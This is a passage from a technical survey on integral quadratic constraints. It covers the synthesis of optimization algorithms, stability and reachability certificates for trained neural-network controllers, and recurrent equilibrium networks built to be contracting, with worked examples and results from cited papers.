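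Interpolation is also useful for ordinary control loops. Van Scoy and Lessard (2022), in *Absolute Stability via Lifting and Interpolation*, derive multipliers for a monotone function by adding interpolation conditions with nonnegative weights. If the function values cancel, the multipliers are the doubly hyperdominant matrices. They also include function values in the Lyapunov function, and report the same slope limits as a Zames–Falb search on seven test plants. But for one plant, a much longer Zames–Falb multiplier was known to give a limit of 0.492 instead of 0.435, and their solver was unreliable at that size. Their derivation covers all inequalities that contain function values and products of an input and an output, but not products of two inputs, which Kharitenko's copositive test later used.

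### Designing the algorithm

B. Van Scoy, R. Freeman and K. Lynch found a faster method in the same three-parameter family, the triple momentum method. With $\rho = 1 - 1/\sqrt\kappa$, its parameters are

$$\alpha = \frac{1+\rho}{L}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\rho^2}{2-\rho}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\rho^2}{(1+\rho)(2-\rho)},$$

and it converges at rate $\rho$ on the whole class. That is the rate Nesterov's method achieves only on quadratics. At $\kappa = 100$ it takes about 22 steps to reduce the error tenfold.

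Lessard and Seiler proved in *Direct Synthesis of Iterative Algorithms With Bounds on Achievable Worst-Case Convergence Rate* (2019) that no algorithm, however much finite memory it has, can beat gradient descent if the sector bound is all we know about the gradient. With the weighted off-by-one constraint, none can beat triple momentum. A better constraint would not change this for functions of many variables, because a lower bound by Drori and Taylor, cited by Hernanz, is of the same order and applies to every method that uses only gradients.

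A grid search is practical for three parameters but not for many. Searching for an algorithm and its proof together is nonconvex, because the unknown coefficients of the algorithm multiply the entries of $P$. C. Scherer and C. Ebenbauer published a convex formulation in 2021. Van Scoy and Bianchin (2026), in *Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization*, explain how a later version works:

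1. Split off the integrator that every algorithm needs and treat it as the plant. The rest of the algorithm is a controller to be designed.
2. Multiply all signals at step $k$ by $\rho^{-k}$, so that convergence at rate $\rho$ becomes ordinary stability.
3. Describe the gradient with a causal Zames–Falb multiplier. If the multiplier is fixed, standard results turn the controller design into LMIs.
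4. To search for the multiplier too, use the fact that linear time-invariant systems with one input and one output can trade places without changing the result. Exchanging the multiplier and the plant makes the conditions linear in all unknowns.

Bisection then finds the smallest $\rho$. Nobody knows an efficient version for general multipliers, which may use future values. *Automated algorithm design for convex optimization problems with linear equality constraints* (2025) applies control synthesis to a related problem, developing a gradient-based algorithm for minimizing strongly convex functions whose variables must satisfy linear equations.

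### Objectives that change over time

An algorithm that converges quickly on a fixed function can perform poorly when the function changes over time. Van Scoy and Bianchin ran gradient descent and triple momentum on a random quadratic whose linear term varied. As the variation became more complex, triple momentum's tracking error grew relative to gradient descent's.

They assume that a known linear system without inputs generates the variation. The error in tracking the moving minimizer can then tend to zero only if the algorithm contains a model of that system and of the harmonics that a nonlinear gradient creates. This model replaces the integrator in step 1, and the rest of the design stays the same.

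Their example has $m = 1$, $L = 10$ and an objective that repeats every six steps. The program returned the algorithm

$$v_{k+6} = v_k - 0.18\,u_k$$

with certified rate 0.9672. This is six separate runs of gradient descent, one for each phase of the period. The step size is close to $2/(L+m)$, and the certified rate is close to the sixth root of the gradient-descent rate $9/11$. Six separate runs of triple momentum would be faster, with a rate of about $0.684^{1/6} \approx 0.939$. The design probably missed this because its multiplier was too short to compare gradients six steps apart, and only those are sure to belong to the same function.

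If the objective changes in a way that follows no known model, the error generally does not vanish. Jakob and Iannelli (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization and Integral Quadratic Constraints*, bound the dynamic regret, which is the total extra cost compared with choosing the best point at every step. They extend IQCs to gradients that vary over time and use a semidefinite program to compute a bound that depends on how far the minimizer moves and how much the objective changes. Unlike standard results of this kind, theirs assumes neither bounded gradients nor a bounded set of allowed points.

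## Stability and reachability certificates for trained neural controllers

In a neural controller, a trained neural network turns measurements into commands. The designer knows every weight, but the network is still hard to analyze because each command may depend on the state through dozens of nested nonlinear functions. Engineers therefore move these functions into $\Delta$ and describe each one only by an inequality.

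### Separating the weights from the activations

A feedforward network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and applies a fixed activation function $\varphi$ to every entry of the result. With two such layers and the state $x$ as input,

$$v^1 = W^1x + b^1, \quad w^1 = \varphi(v^1), \quad v^2 = W^2w^1 + b^2, \quad w^2 = \varphi(v^2), \quad u = W^3w^2 + b^3 .$$

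Only the two equations with $\varphi$ are nonlinear. The others fit into one matrix equation:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v^1 \\ v^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & W^3 \\ W^1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w^1 \\ w^2 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} b^3 \\ b^1 \\ b^2 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Adding the plant, $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$, gives a system $G$ that is linear apart from the constant biases. The stacked vectors $w$ and $v$ are its input and output. The activation functions, one per neuron, make up $\Delta$. The loop is now a Lur'e system with many channels, and the rewriting has not changed its behavior.

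The common activation functions tanh and ReLU lie in the sector $[0,1]$ and have slopes between 0 and 1. Each neuron adds one inequality with its own weight, so a network with two layers of 32 neurons adds 64 unknowns to the semidefinite program.

### Why the sector has to be local

One neuron is enough to show the main difficulty. Take the loop

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - \tanh(x(k)) .$$

In the loop $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k - \tanh(x_k)$, the state would grow by 20% at each step without control. If we write $\tanh(x) = sx$, each step multiplies the state by $1.2 - s$, so the state shrinks when $s$ is above 0.2. The global sector $[0,1]$ also allows $s = 0$, for which the loop diverges, so no proof based on this sector can establish stability, even for a tiny region around the origin. Every unstable plant has this problem if the controller acts only through such activations.

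For $|x| \le \delta$, tanh lies in the narrower sector from $\tanh(\delta)/\delta$ to 1. At $\delta = 3.99$ the lower slope is still 0.25. With $V = x^2$, $w = \tanh(x)$ and weight 0.96 on the local sector bound,

$$(1.2x - w)^2 - x^2 + 2(0.96)(w - 0.25x)(x - w) = -0.04x^2 - 0.92w^2 .$$

The sector term is nonnegative when $|x| \le 3.99$, so $x^2$ decreases at every step. The state therefore stays in this interval, where the sector bound holds.

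Wider intervals also work until the lower slope falls to 0.2, which happens just below $\delta = 5$. At that point $\tanh(x) = 0.2x$, so $x(k+1) = x(k)$, and from any larger value the state grows. The certified interval is therefore the whole region of attraction, but such an exact match is not typical of larger systems.

### From intervals to a region of attraction

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extended this argument to networks with several layers. They first choose an interval for each input of the first layer. Since tanh is increasing, the ends of that interval give the range of the neuron's output. If the outputs $w_j$ lie within $r_j$ of $c_j$, then a neuron in the next layer with weights $y_j$ and bias $b$ has an input within

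$$\sum_j |y_j|\,r_j \quad \text{of} \quad \sum_j y_jc_j + b .$$

Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval, and therefore a local sector, for every neuron. For example, suppose the inputs to two first-layer neurons stay within $\pm0.5$. Their outputs then stay within $\pm0.462$, and a second-layer neuron with weights $0.6$ and $-0.8$ receives an input within $\pm0.647$. On that range tanh lies in the sector $[0.88, 1]$. The interval may be wider than necessary, because the two first-layer outputs depend on the same state and may never reach their extremes together.

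The local sectors also work around a nonzero equilibrium $x_*$, which is useful because biases usually shift the equilibrium. Each sector is then centered on the neuron's equilibrium point $(v_*, \varphi(v_*))$. For a tanh neuron with $v_* = 1$ and inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the slopes measured from that point lie between 0.287 and 0.599, well below 1 because the neuron is already partly saturated.

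Let $\tilde x$, $\tilde v$ and $\tilde w$ be deviations from equilibrium, let $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$ be the local sector of neuron $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the permitted deviation of first-layer input $i$. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues asks for a positive definite matrix $P$ and weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that meet two conditions. With $V = \tilde x^\top P\tilde x$, the first is

$$V(k+1) - V(k) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\tilde w_i - \alpha_i\tilde v_i)(\beta_i\tilde v_i - \tilde w_i) < 0$$

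for all nonzero $(\tilde x, \tilde w)$, whether or not the network could produce that $\tilde w$. The second is

$$\begin{bmatrix} \delta_i^2 & W^1_i \\ W_i^{1\top} & P \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every first-layer neuron } i,$$

where $W^1_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W^1$. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid $\tilde x^\top P\tilde x \le 1$ then converges to $x_*$.

The second condition is equivalent to $W^1_iP^{-1}W_i^{1\top} \le \delta_i^2$. The left side is the square of the largest deviation of input $i$ within the ellipsoid, so the condition keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where the sectors are valid. If the state is in the ellipsoid at step $k$, all sector terms are nonnegative, $V$ decreases, and the state is still in the ellipsoid at step $k+1$.

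Both conditions are LMIs, and the solver minimizes the trace of $P$ to find a large ellipsoid. The interval widths must be chosen beforehand. Narrower intervals give tighter sectors but leave less room for the ellipsoid. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

If the network receives measurements $Cx$ instead of the full state, the method only needs $W^1C$ in place of $W^1$. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) uses the same combination of local sectors and interval bounds for networks that control a reaction–diffusion process from the edge of its domain.

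### Adding unmodeled dynamics

The second theorem allows the plant to contain an uncertain component too. That component must satisfy a hard IQC with a filter $\Psi$, whose output is $z$, and a matrix $M$. The filter's state $\xi$ joins the plant's state, and the first condition becomes

$$V(k+1) - V(k) + z^\top Mz + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - \alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i - w_i) < 0 ,$$

where $V$ is now a quadratic function of $(x,\xi)$. This theorem assumes that the equilibrium is at the origin.

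Summing over the steps, as in the proof by stored energy, shows that $V$ never exceeds its starting value, although it may rise at some steps. A state that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there. The filter starts at rest, so the certified region is the set of states $x$ for which $(x, 0)$ lies in the ellipsoid.

Once the proof includes filters, it can also use them to describe the activations. In addition to the local sectors, Yin and colleagues use the off-by-one constraint, which compares a neuron's input and output at successive steps. For tanh on a known interval, the slope restriction uses the smaller of the two endpoint slopes as its lower bound and the maximum slope, 1, as its upper bound.

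### A pendulum with limited torque

The first test was an inverted pendulum 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg and a motor limited to 0.7 Nm of torque. Gravity exerts a torque of about $0.74\sin\theta$ Nm at angle $\theta$ from upright, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum still beyond about 72 degrees. Yin and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. They set the biases to zero to keep the upright position an equilibrium.

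This loop contains three kinds of nonlinearity, and each has its own constraint:

- **Gravity.** The difference $\theta - \sin\theta$ goes into the uncertain block. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees) it lies in the sector $[0, 0.087]$ and has slopes between 0 and 0.2548. The proof uses both facts, the second through an off-by-one constraint.
- **The activations.** First-layer inputs stay within $\pm0.1$, where tanh lies in the sector $[0.997, 1]$. The proof uses only local sectors for the network.
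- **The torque limit.** If the interval bounds allow commands up to $\bar u$, the saturation lies in the sector $[0.7/\bar u, 1]$.

The program returned an ellipse of angles and angular speeds that lies inside both assumed ranges, so the assumptions hold along every trajectory that starts in it. The theorem applies to discrete-time systems, so the certificate covers a discretized model of the pendulum. Training used time steps of 0.02 seconds.

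### Steering a car with an uncertain actuator

The second test was lane keeping at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The model has four states: the distance to the lane edge, the angle between car and road, and the rates of change of both. The network again had two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle was limited to 30 degrees. Between the limiter and the car, Yin and colleagues added unmodeled linear time-invariant dynamics with gain at most 0.1. They ran the analysis twice, with and without the off-by-one constraint on the activations:

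| | Local sectors only | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of $P_x^{-1}$ | $3.2\times10^5$ | $1.1\times10^6$ |
| Relative volume of certified region | 1 | 1.85 |
| Widest first-layer interval with a certificate | $\pm0.67$ | $\pm1.4$ |

$P_x$ is the part of $P$ that belongs to the car's states, and the first two rows are for first-layer inputs within $\pm0.6$. The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.85. Yin and colleagues describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would mean a factor of 3.4.

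The last row shows how much looser the sectors can be when the proof also uses slopes. The lower slope of a first-layer sector is 0.87 at $\pm0.67$ and only 0.63 at $\pm1.4$. Using slopes adds one filter state per neuron. With 64 neurons and four car states, $P$ has 2346 different entries instead of 10, not counting the filter for the actuator. A later section covers how this growth affects deep networks.

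Training included curves with radii down to 200 m, but the certificate is for a straight road. A constant curve would shift the equilibrium away from the origin, and the second theorem does not apply to such an equilibrium.

### Other ways to find the region

For a positive system, whose states stay nonnegative, checking constant gains is enough to prove stability if the sector bound holds everywhere. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues prove a local version. If the bound holds only for outputs $y$ between 0 and $\bar y$, every trajectory whose output stays in that range converges exponentially. For one positive system, they report a larger region of attraction than Yin and colleagues' method gives.

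Their example has a plant that is unstable without control:

$$\dot x = \begin{bmatrix} -7 & 5 \\ 6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}u, \qquad y = x_1 + x_2 .$$

The theorem applies if the network's output $u$ lies between $-3y$ and $-1.276y$. The check computes lower and upper lines through the origin for each layer in turn, which gives one sector for the whole network instead of one for each neuron. The trained network stays in the required sector up to $\bar y = 12.2$.

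The last step is to find starting points from which $y$ never exceeds 12.2. For suitable positive weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, the sum $p_1x_1 + p_2x_2$ never increases. This sum always lies between the smaller weight times $y$ and the larger weight times $y$. The smaller weight here is about 0.42 times the larger, so $y$ can never exceed its initial value divided by 0.42. Starting points with $y$ up to about 5.1 are therefore safe. This calculation took half a millisecond, compared with 1.03 seconds for the program of Yin and colleagues.

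A second method gave a still larger region. It uses a quadratic Lyapunov function and enlarges an ellipse as long as the function decreases at sampled points on the boundary. The reported ellipse extends to $x_1 = 16.1$ on the $x_1$ axis, where $y$ is well above 12.2, so the sector bound does not support that part. The result there depends on the samples, which could miss a point where the function increases.

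The comparison also favors the new methods because Yin and colleagues' ellipse has to work for states of either sign, while the positive-systems theorem covers only nonnegative ones. The method does not yet allow biases, and the only evidence for a larger region is this two-state example.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) replaces quadratic inequalities with polynomial ones. The conditions $w \ge 0$, $w \ge v$ and $w(w-v) = 0$ exactly describe a ReLU with input $v$ and output $w$. To restrict the analysis to a region, the method adds a polynomial inequality that holds there.

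### Stability margins

A region of attraction shows which starting points are safe, but aviation regulators usually ask how far the plant can differ from its model. The traditional measures are the gain margin and the phase margin, which measure how much the loop's gain or phase alone can change before the loop becomes unstable. A loop can have large margins of both kinds and still become unstable when gain and phase change slightly together.

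Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, use the disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, the command passes through an unknown factor

$$\frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 0.353$, the gain alone can vary between 0.70 and 1.43 times its nominal value (about 3 decibels either way), or the phase alone can vary by 20 degrees. To cover time-varying and nonlinear errors, the analysis replaces the number $\delta$ with a component whose gain is at most $\alpha$. One matrix inequality then combines this gain bound with the sector bounds of the activations, and bisection finds the largest $\alpha$ that a given controller tolerates.

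Their controller has an internal state, so it can use past measurements when it does not receive the full plant state. The certificate is global, even though it uses the global sector $[0,1]$, because the controller also has a linear path that bypasses the activations. If every activation has zero gain, this path remains and can stabilize the plant by itself. In the scalar example, the command $u = -0.7x - 0.5\tanh(x)$ multiplies the state by a factor between 0 and 0.5 for every gain in the global sector. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives similar conditions for controllers that also have a linear path but no internal state.

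To train a controller with a guaranteed margin, Junnarkar and colleagues alternate between two steps. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to increase the reward. If the new controller has no certificate, a semidefinite program replaces it with a nearby one that does. (Other researchers choose a network structure that satisfies a constraint before training begins.)

They tested this on a simulated cart that carries a flexible steel rod. The reward, at most 4000, favored small motions and small forces. The figures are approximate averages over three training runs:

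| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained neural networks | none | 3000 |
| Neural network with certificate | 3 dB and 20° | 2250 |
| Linear controller with certificate | 3 dB and 20° | 1500 |

The network with a certificate achieved one and a half times the reward of the linear controller with the same guarantee, but a quarter less than the unconstrained networks. The guarantee covers a simplified model with a rigid rod and plants that differ from it by no more than the disk allows. The matrix inequality does not establish whether the plant with the flexible rod falls within that range. It also omits the simulation's 20-newton force limit.

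*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains controllers with certificates. It uses constraints that hold at every instant and leaves integral constraints to future work.

Instead of asking for convergence to an equilibrium, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, bound how far the neural loop can stray from a reference loop with a trusted controller. If $\pi$ is the network, $\pi_*$ the trusted controller, and $y$ and $\hat y$ the outputs of the two loops, the commands differ by

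$$\left[\pi(y) - \pi(\hat y)\right] + \left[\pi(\hat y) - \pi_*(\hat y)\right].$$

The first bracket equals a matrix of the network's slopes times the difference $y - \hat y$, and the second is the training error along the reference trajectory. Both loops start from the same state, so their difference starts at zero. Zenati and colleagues use IQCs and a dissipation inequality to bound the energy and the peak of $y - \hat y$, relative to the combined size of the two outputs. They apply the method to a robot arm and a model of the Apollo lander.

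### Reachable sets over a fixed number of steps

Sometimes an engineer needs to know only whether a vehicle will reach a target area within a second without hitting anything. The answer depends on which states the loop can reach at each step. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) computes sets guaranteed to contain all of these states.

Their program for one step combines three quadratic expressions:

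1. $q_{\text{in}}$ is nonnegative for every state in the current set, which can be a polytope or an ellipsoid.
2. $q_{\text{net}}$ is nonnegative for all signals that the network can produce. It combines the exact conditions for each ReLU with slope restrictions between pairs of neurons.
3. $q_{\text{out}}$ is zero or negative exactly when the next state lies in a candidate set.

If $q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{net}} + q_{\text{out}} \le 0$ for all values of the variables, then $q_{\text{out}} \le 0$ for every actual transition, so the candidate set contains all possible next states. Subject to this condition, the solver moves each face of a polytope inward as far as possible, or minimizes the volume of an ellipsoid. The result becomes the current set for the next step.

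The proof does not involve an equilibrium, and biases cause no difficulty. It can also handle limits on the command, because clipping a number to an interval is the same as passing it through two more ReLU layers.

Hu and colleagues trained networks to imitate model predictive controllers, which choose each command by optimizing a predicted trajectory. The first network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and controlled a mass on a line. They used the program to prove that every start with position between 2.5 and 3 and velocity within $\pm0.25$ leads to position and velocity within $\pm0.25$ after six steps, without the speed ever exceeding 1. The second network had two layers of 32 neurons and flew a six-state quadrotor model that started near a position limit and moved toward it. They proved that, over ten steps (one second), the quadrotor stays within the limit and reaches its target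 box.

### How the errors grow

Every step adds some error, so the next step starts from a set that is already too large. For example, if the scalar loop $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) - \tanh(x(k))$ starts from all states within $\pm1$, the exact sets are $\pm0.438$ after one step and $\pm0.114$ after two.

A crude method first bounds the command, here by $\pm0.762$, and then allows any command within that bound at any state. This gives $\pm1.96$ after one step, so the set appears to grow. A better method keeps the link between state and command by writing $\tanh(x) = 0.762x + e$, with $|e| \le 0.082$ on this interval. This gives $\pm0.520$ after one step, and repeating the calculation from there gives $\pm0.162$ after two. These bounds are 19% and 42% too large, respectively.

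The shape of the sets also causes errors. Suppose each step turns the plane by 45 degrees and the analysis encloses the result in an upright square. The exact set keeps its size, but the side of the square grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each step, reaching 16 times its original length after eight steps. Adding diagonal faces would solve the problem here, and Hu and colleagues used eight faces in their two-state example. They found that good faces are hard to choose in higher dimensions and used ellipsoids for the quadrotor.

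*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the semidefinite program with linear bounds like the one for tanh above. These bounds are looser for a given starting set, but they are fast enough to compute that the method can split the set into many pieces and analyze each separately. In the scalar example, splitting the interval at zero makes the first step exact. Everett and colleagues report a fivefold reduction in error in $1/150$ of the time Reach-SDP needed. They also allow for noise in the measurements and the plant, and they applied the method to a system with 270 states.

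Errors still accumulate over many steps, because the method computes each set from the one before. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) reduces this accumulation in the reverse problem, finding the states from which a network will drive the system into a given set. After a first pass, it refines the sets with linear programs that each cover several steps. This reduced the error in the final set by 88% and took 2.5 times as long.

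A reachable set for step 10 bounds the state only at that step. If that set lies inside a certified region of attraction for the same loop, the two certificates together cover all later time, because the reachable sets prove that the state arrives in the region and the Lyapunov function proves that it then converges.

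## Networks built to satisfy a constraint before training

A designer who trains a network and then checks it may find no certificate, and must then change the weights and check again. The designer can instead choose, before training, a family of networks that all satisfy a given constraint. Training stays within this family, so the proof applies to any network it produces.

### Comparing two trajectories

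Each training step changes the biases and so shifts the loop's equilibrium, and a sector bound centered on the equilibrium would have to follow. An incremental constraint avoids the problem by comparing two runs of the same system. Let $\Delta u_k$ and $\Delta y_k$ be the differences between the inputs and outputs of the two runs at step $k$. The system satisfies the incremental constraint with matrix $M$ if

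$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta u_k\\ \Delta y_k\end{bmatrix}^{\top} M\begin{bmatrix}\Delta u_k\\ \Delta y_k\end{bmatrix}\ \ge\ -d(a,b)\quad\text{for every } T,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the initial states and $d$ is a nonnegative function that vanishes when they are equal. If $M$ has diagonal blocks $\gamma^2 I$ and $-I$ and zeros elsewhere, this bounds the incremental gain by $\gamma$.

A system is contracting if two runs with the same input forget their initial states exponentially:

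$$|x^a_k - x^b_k| \le c\,\alpha^k\,|a-b|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1 .$$

Both runs contain the same biases, which cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 satisfies $\Delta w(\Delta v-\Delta w)\ge 0$ for any two inputs, where $\Delta v$ is the difference between the inputs and $\Delta w$ is the difference between the outputs, so the proof does not require finding an equilibrium.

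Contraction is a stronger requirement than stability around one point, and fewer constraints are available to prove it. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) note in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* that the constraints comparing different neurons with the same activation no longer apply. The function linking $\Delta v$ to $\Delta w$ depends on each neuron's operating point, so it differs from neuron to neuron.

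### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a linear system in feedback with activations:

$$\begin{aligned} x_{k+1} &= Ax_k + B_1w_k + B_2u_k + b_x, \\ v_k &= C_1x_k + D_{11}w_k + D_{12}u_k + b_v, \qquad w_k=\varphi(v_k), \\ y_k &= C_2x_k + D_{21}w_k + D_{22}u_k + b_y . \end{aligned}$$

The matrix $D_{11}$ lets neurons feed one another within a single time step. If its nonzero entries are all below the diagonal, the neurons can be evaluated one after another, as in a layered network. Otherwise $w_k$ is defined by an equation that must have exactly one solution.

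With $V = \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x$ and a positive weight for each neuron, contraction follows from a matrix inequality of the usual kind. For fixed network weights it is an LMI, but during training the network weights are unknown too, and they multiply $P$. Revay and colleagues remove these products by multiplying the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and the equation for $v_k$ by the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of neuron weights. Writing $F=EA$, $\mathcal B=EB_1$, $\mathcal C=\Lambda C_1$ and $\mathcal D=\Lambda D_{11}$, they require

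$$H=\begin{bmatrix} E+E^\top-R & -\mathcal C^\top & F^\top\\ -\mathcal C & 2\Lambda-\mathcal D-\mathcal D^\top & \mathcal B^\top\\ F & \mathcal B & R\end{bmatrix}>0$$

for some matrix $R$. The network is then contracting, with $P=E^\top R^{-1}E$. The middle block also guarantees that the equation for $w_k$ has exactly one solution, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

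Every block of $H$ contains at least one matrix that can be chosen freely, so one can choose a positive definite $H$ first and then read the network weights off its blocks. Setting $H=X^\top X+\epsilon I$, with any square matrix $X$ and a small $\epsilon>0$, guarantees that $H$ is positive definite. Training adjusts $X$ and a few other unrestricted parameters by ordinary gradient descent, without solving a semidefinite program, and the network is contracting at every training step.

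A network with one state and one neuron shows how this works. Let

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}2&0&1\\-1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=\begin{bmatrix}5&-1&2\\-1&2&1\\2&1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

This product is already positive definite, so we can leave out $\epsilon$. The blocks give $R=2$, $F=2$, $\mathcal B=1$, $\mathcal C=1$, $\Lambda=1$ and $E=(5+2)/2=3.5$. Without inputs and biases, the network is

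$$x_{k+1}=\tfrac47x_k+\tfrac27\varphi(x_k).$$

Since $\varphi$ has slopes between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the distance between two states by a factor between $4/7$ and $6/7$. Changing the entries of $X$ changes the factor, but it always stays below 1.

A similar construction enforces a chosen incremental constraint, such as a gain bound. The family remains large, containing all stable linear systems and all feedforward networks. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) addresses how to shrink the network's state without losing its guarantees.

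Revay and colleagues tested the networks on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet, shaken on the ground by a device on its wing. Each network had about 118,000 parameters. They searched for the pair of inputs that produced the largest incremental gain:

| Guaranteed gain bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | contraction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
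| Prediction error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

A tight bound reduces accuracy, but requiring contraction alone reduced it little here. With loose bounds, the REN slightly outperformed a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent network without guarantees.

### Adding a network to a working controller

A contracting controller does not by itself make the loop contracting, because the plant may be unstable. The Youla construction from linear control theory solves this by changing what the network receives. Start with a linear plant, $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+d_k$ and $y_k=Cx_k$, and a controller that already stabilizes it:

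$$\hat x_{k+1}=A\hat x_k+Bu_k+L\tilde y_k,\qquad \tilde y_k=y_k-C\hat x_k,\qquad u_k=-K\hat x_k+\tilde u_k .$$

The first equation is an observer, which computes an estimate $\hat x$ of the state. The network receives only $\tilde y$, the difference between the measurement and its predicted value, and puts out the correction $\tilde u$. The estimation error $e=x-\hat x$ obeys

$$e_{k+1}=(A-LC)\,e_k+d_k .$$

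The correction cancels out because it affects the plant and the observer equally, so the network's output never feeds back into its input. Any contracting network with finite incremental gain therefore keeps the whole loop contracting. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also states the converse, that every controller that makes the loop contracting with finite incremental gain can be written in this form.

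They compared this arrangement with a network that reads $y$ directly and adds its output to the same base controller. The test used a linear plant whose optimal controller is close to instability. Some of the directly connected networks appeared stable over the training period but became unstable in longer runs. The Youla networks stayed stable at every stage of training.

For nonlinear plants with incomplete or noisy measurements, the cancellation can fail. Barbara and colleagues give the example

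$$x_{k+1}=0.5|x_k|+u_k+d_k,\qquad \hat x_{k+1}=0.5|\hat x_k|+u_k,\qquad u_k=\min(2.5-5\tilde y_k,\,0)$$

with $\tilde y=x-\hat x$ and the reference signal set to zero here. Because of the absolute values, the error now depends on $u$. With a constant disturbance $d=2$, the run from $x=0$, $\hat x=-1$ settles near $-1.44$. The run from $x=-1$, $\hat x=0$ ends up cycling through about $-0.92$, $-9.33$ and $6.31$. Barbara and colleagues prove that a weaker property survives: two runs with the same inputs approach each other to within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, they converge.

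### When the plant model is wrong

The cancellation also fails if the model is inaccurate. If the true plant has the matrix $A'$ instead of $A$, the error equation gains the term $(A'-A)x_k$, and $x_k$ depends on the network's output, so contraction of the network is no longer enough.

*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) had already combined RENs with the Youla construction for uncertain systems. Barbara and colleagues give a condition based on incremental constraints. They treat everything except the network as one contracting system with input $\tilde u$, the correction, and output $\tilde y$, the prediction error. If this system's incremental gain is at most $\mu$ and the network's is at most $\gamma$, then $\mu\gamma<1$ guarantees that the loop is contracting and has finite incremental gain. Filters can make the bound tighter at some frequencies than at others. The guarantee holds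 at every training step for all plants that satisfy the bound $\mu$, but it does not cover other plants.

One test used a linearized model of a cart balancing a pole. The pole's mass was unknown but lay between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The REN with a gain bound performed close to the best linear time-invariant controller designed for each mass separately. An LSTM added directly to the base controller did well over most of the range but was unstable for light poles.

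Connecting a gain-bounded REN to $y$ instead of $\tilde y$ also preserved the guarantee, but performance dropped sharply. The correction affects $y$ much more strongly than it affects $\tilde y$, so the small-gain condition limited this network to a much smaller gain.

### Learning the multiplier with the network

A REN needs its constraint before training begins, when nobody knows which constraint suits the task. Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, let training choose it. Their application is an observer for a plant with an unknown part $g$:

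$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k)+g(x_k),\qquad \hat x_{k+1}=f(\hat x_k)+\hat g(\hat x_k)+L\bigl(y_k-h(\hat x_k)\bigr).$$

Here $y_k=h(x_k)$ is the measurement and $\hat g$ is a memoryless network trained to approximate $g$. If the observer is contracting, the estimation error shrinks to a level determined by the difference between $\hat g$ and $g$.

A looser bound on the network's incremental gain allows a more flexible network but guarantees only slower contraction. Suppose that, without the network, each step halves the distance between two estimates. With a network of incremental gain at most $\rho$, each step multiplies the distance by at most $0.5+\rho$. The squared distance is then multiplied by at most $\beta=(0.5+\rho)^2$, which is 0.49 for $\rho=0.2$ and 0.81 for $\rho=0.4$.

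Before training, Virdis and colleagues solve a semidefinite program for several values of $\beta$. Each solution contains a storage matrix $P_i$, a multiplier $\Pi_i$ and the product $Y_i=P_iL_i$, where $L_i$ is an observer gain. For fixed $\beta$ the conditions are linear matrix inequalities in these unknowns. A certificate for a fast rate is also valid for any slower one, so all of them are valid at the slowest rate, $\beta_{\max}$. By convexity, so is every mixture

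$$P=\sum_i a_iP_i,\quad Y=\sum_i a_iY_i,\quad \Pi=\sum_i a_i\Pi_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\zeta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\zeta_j}} .$$

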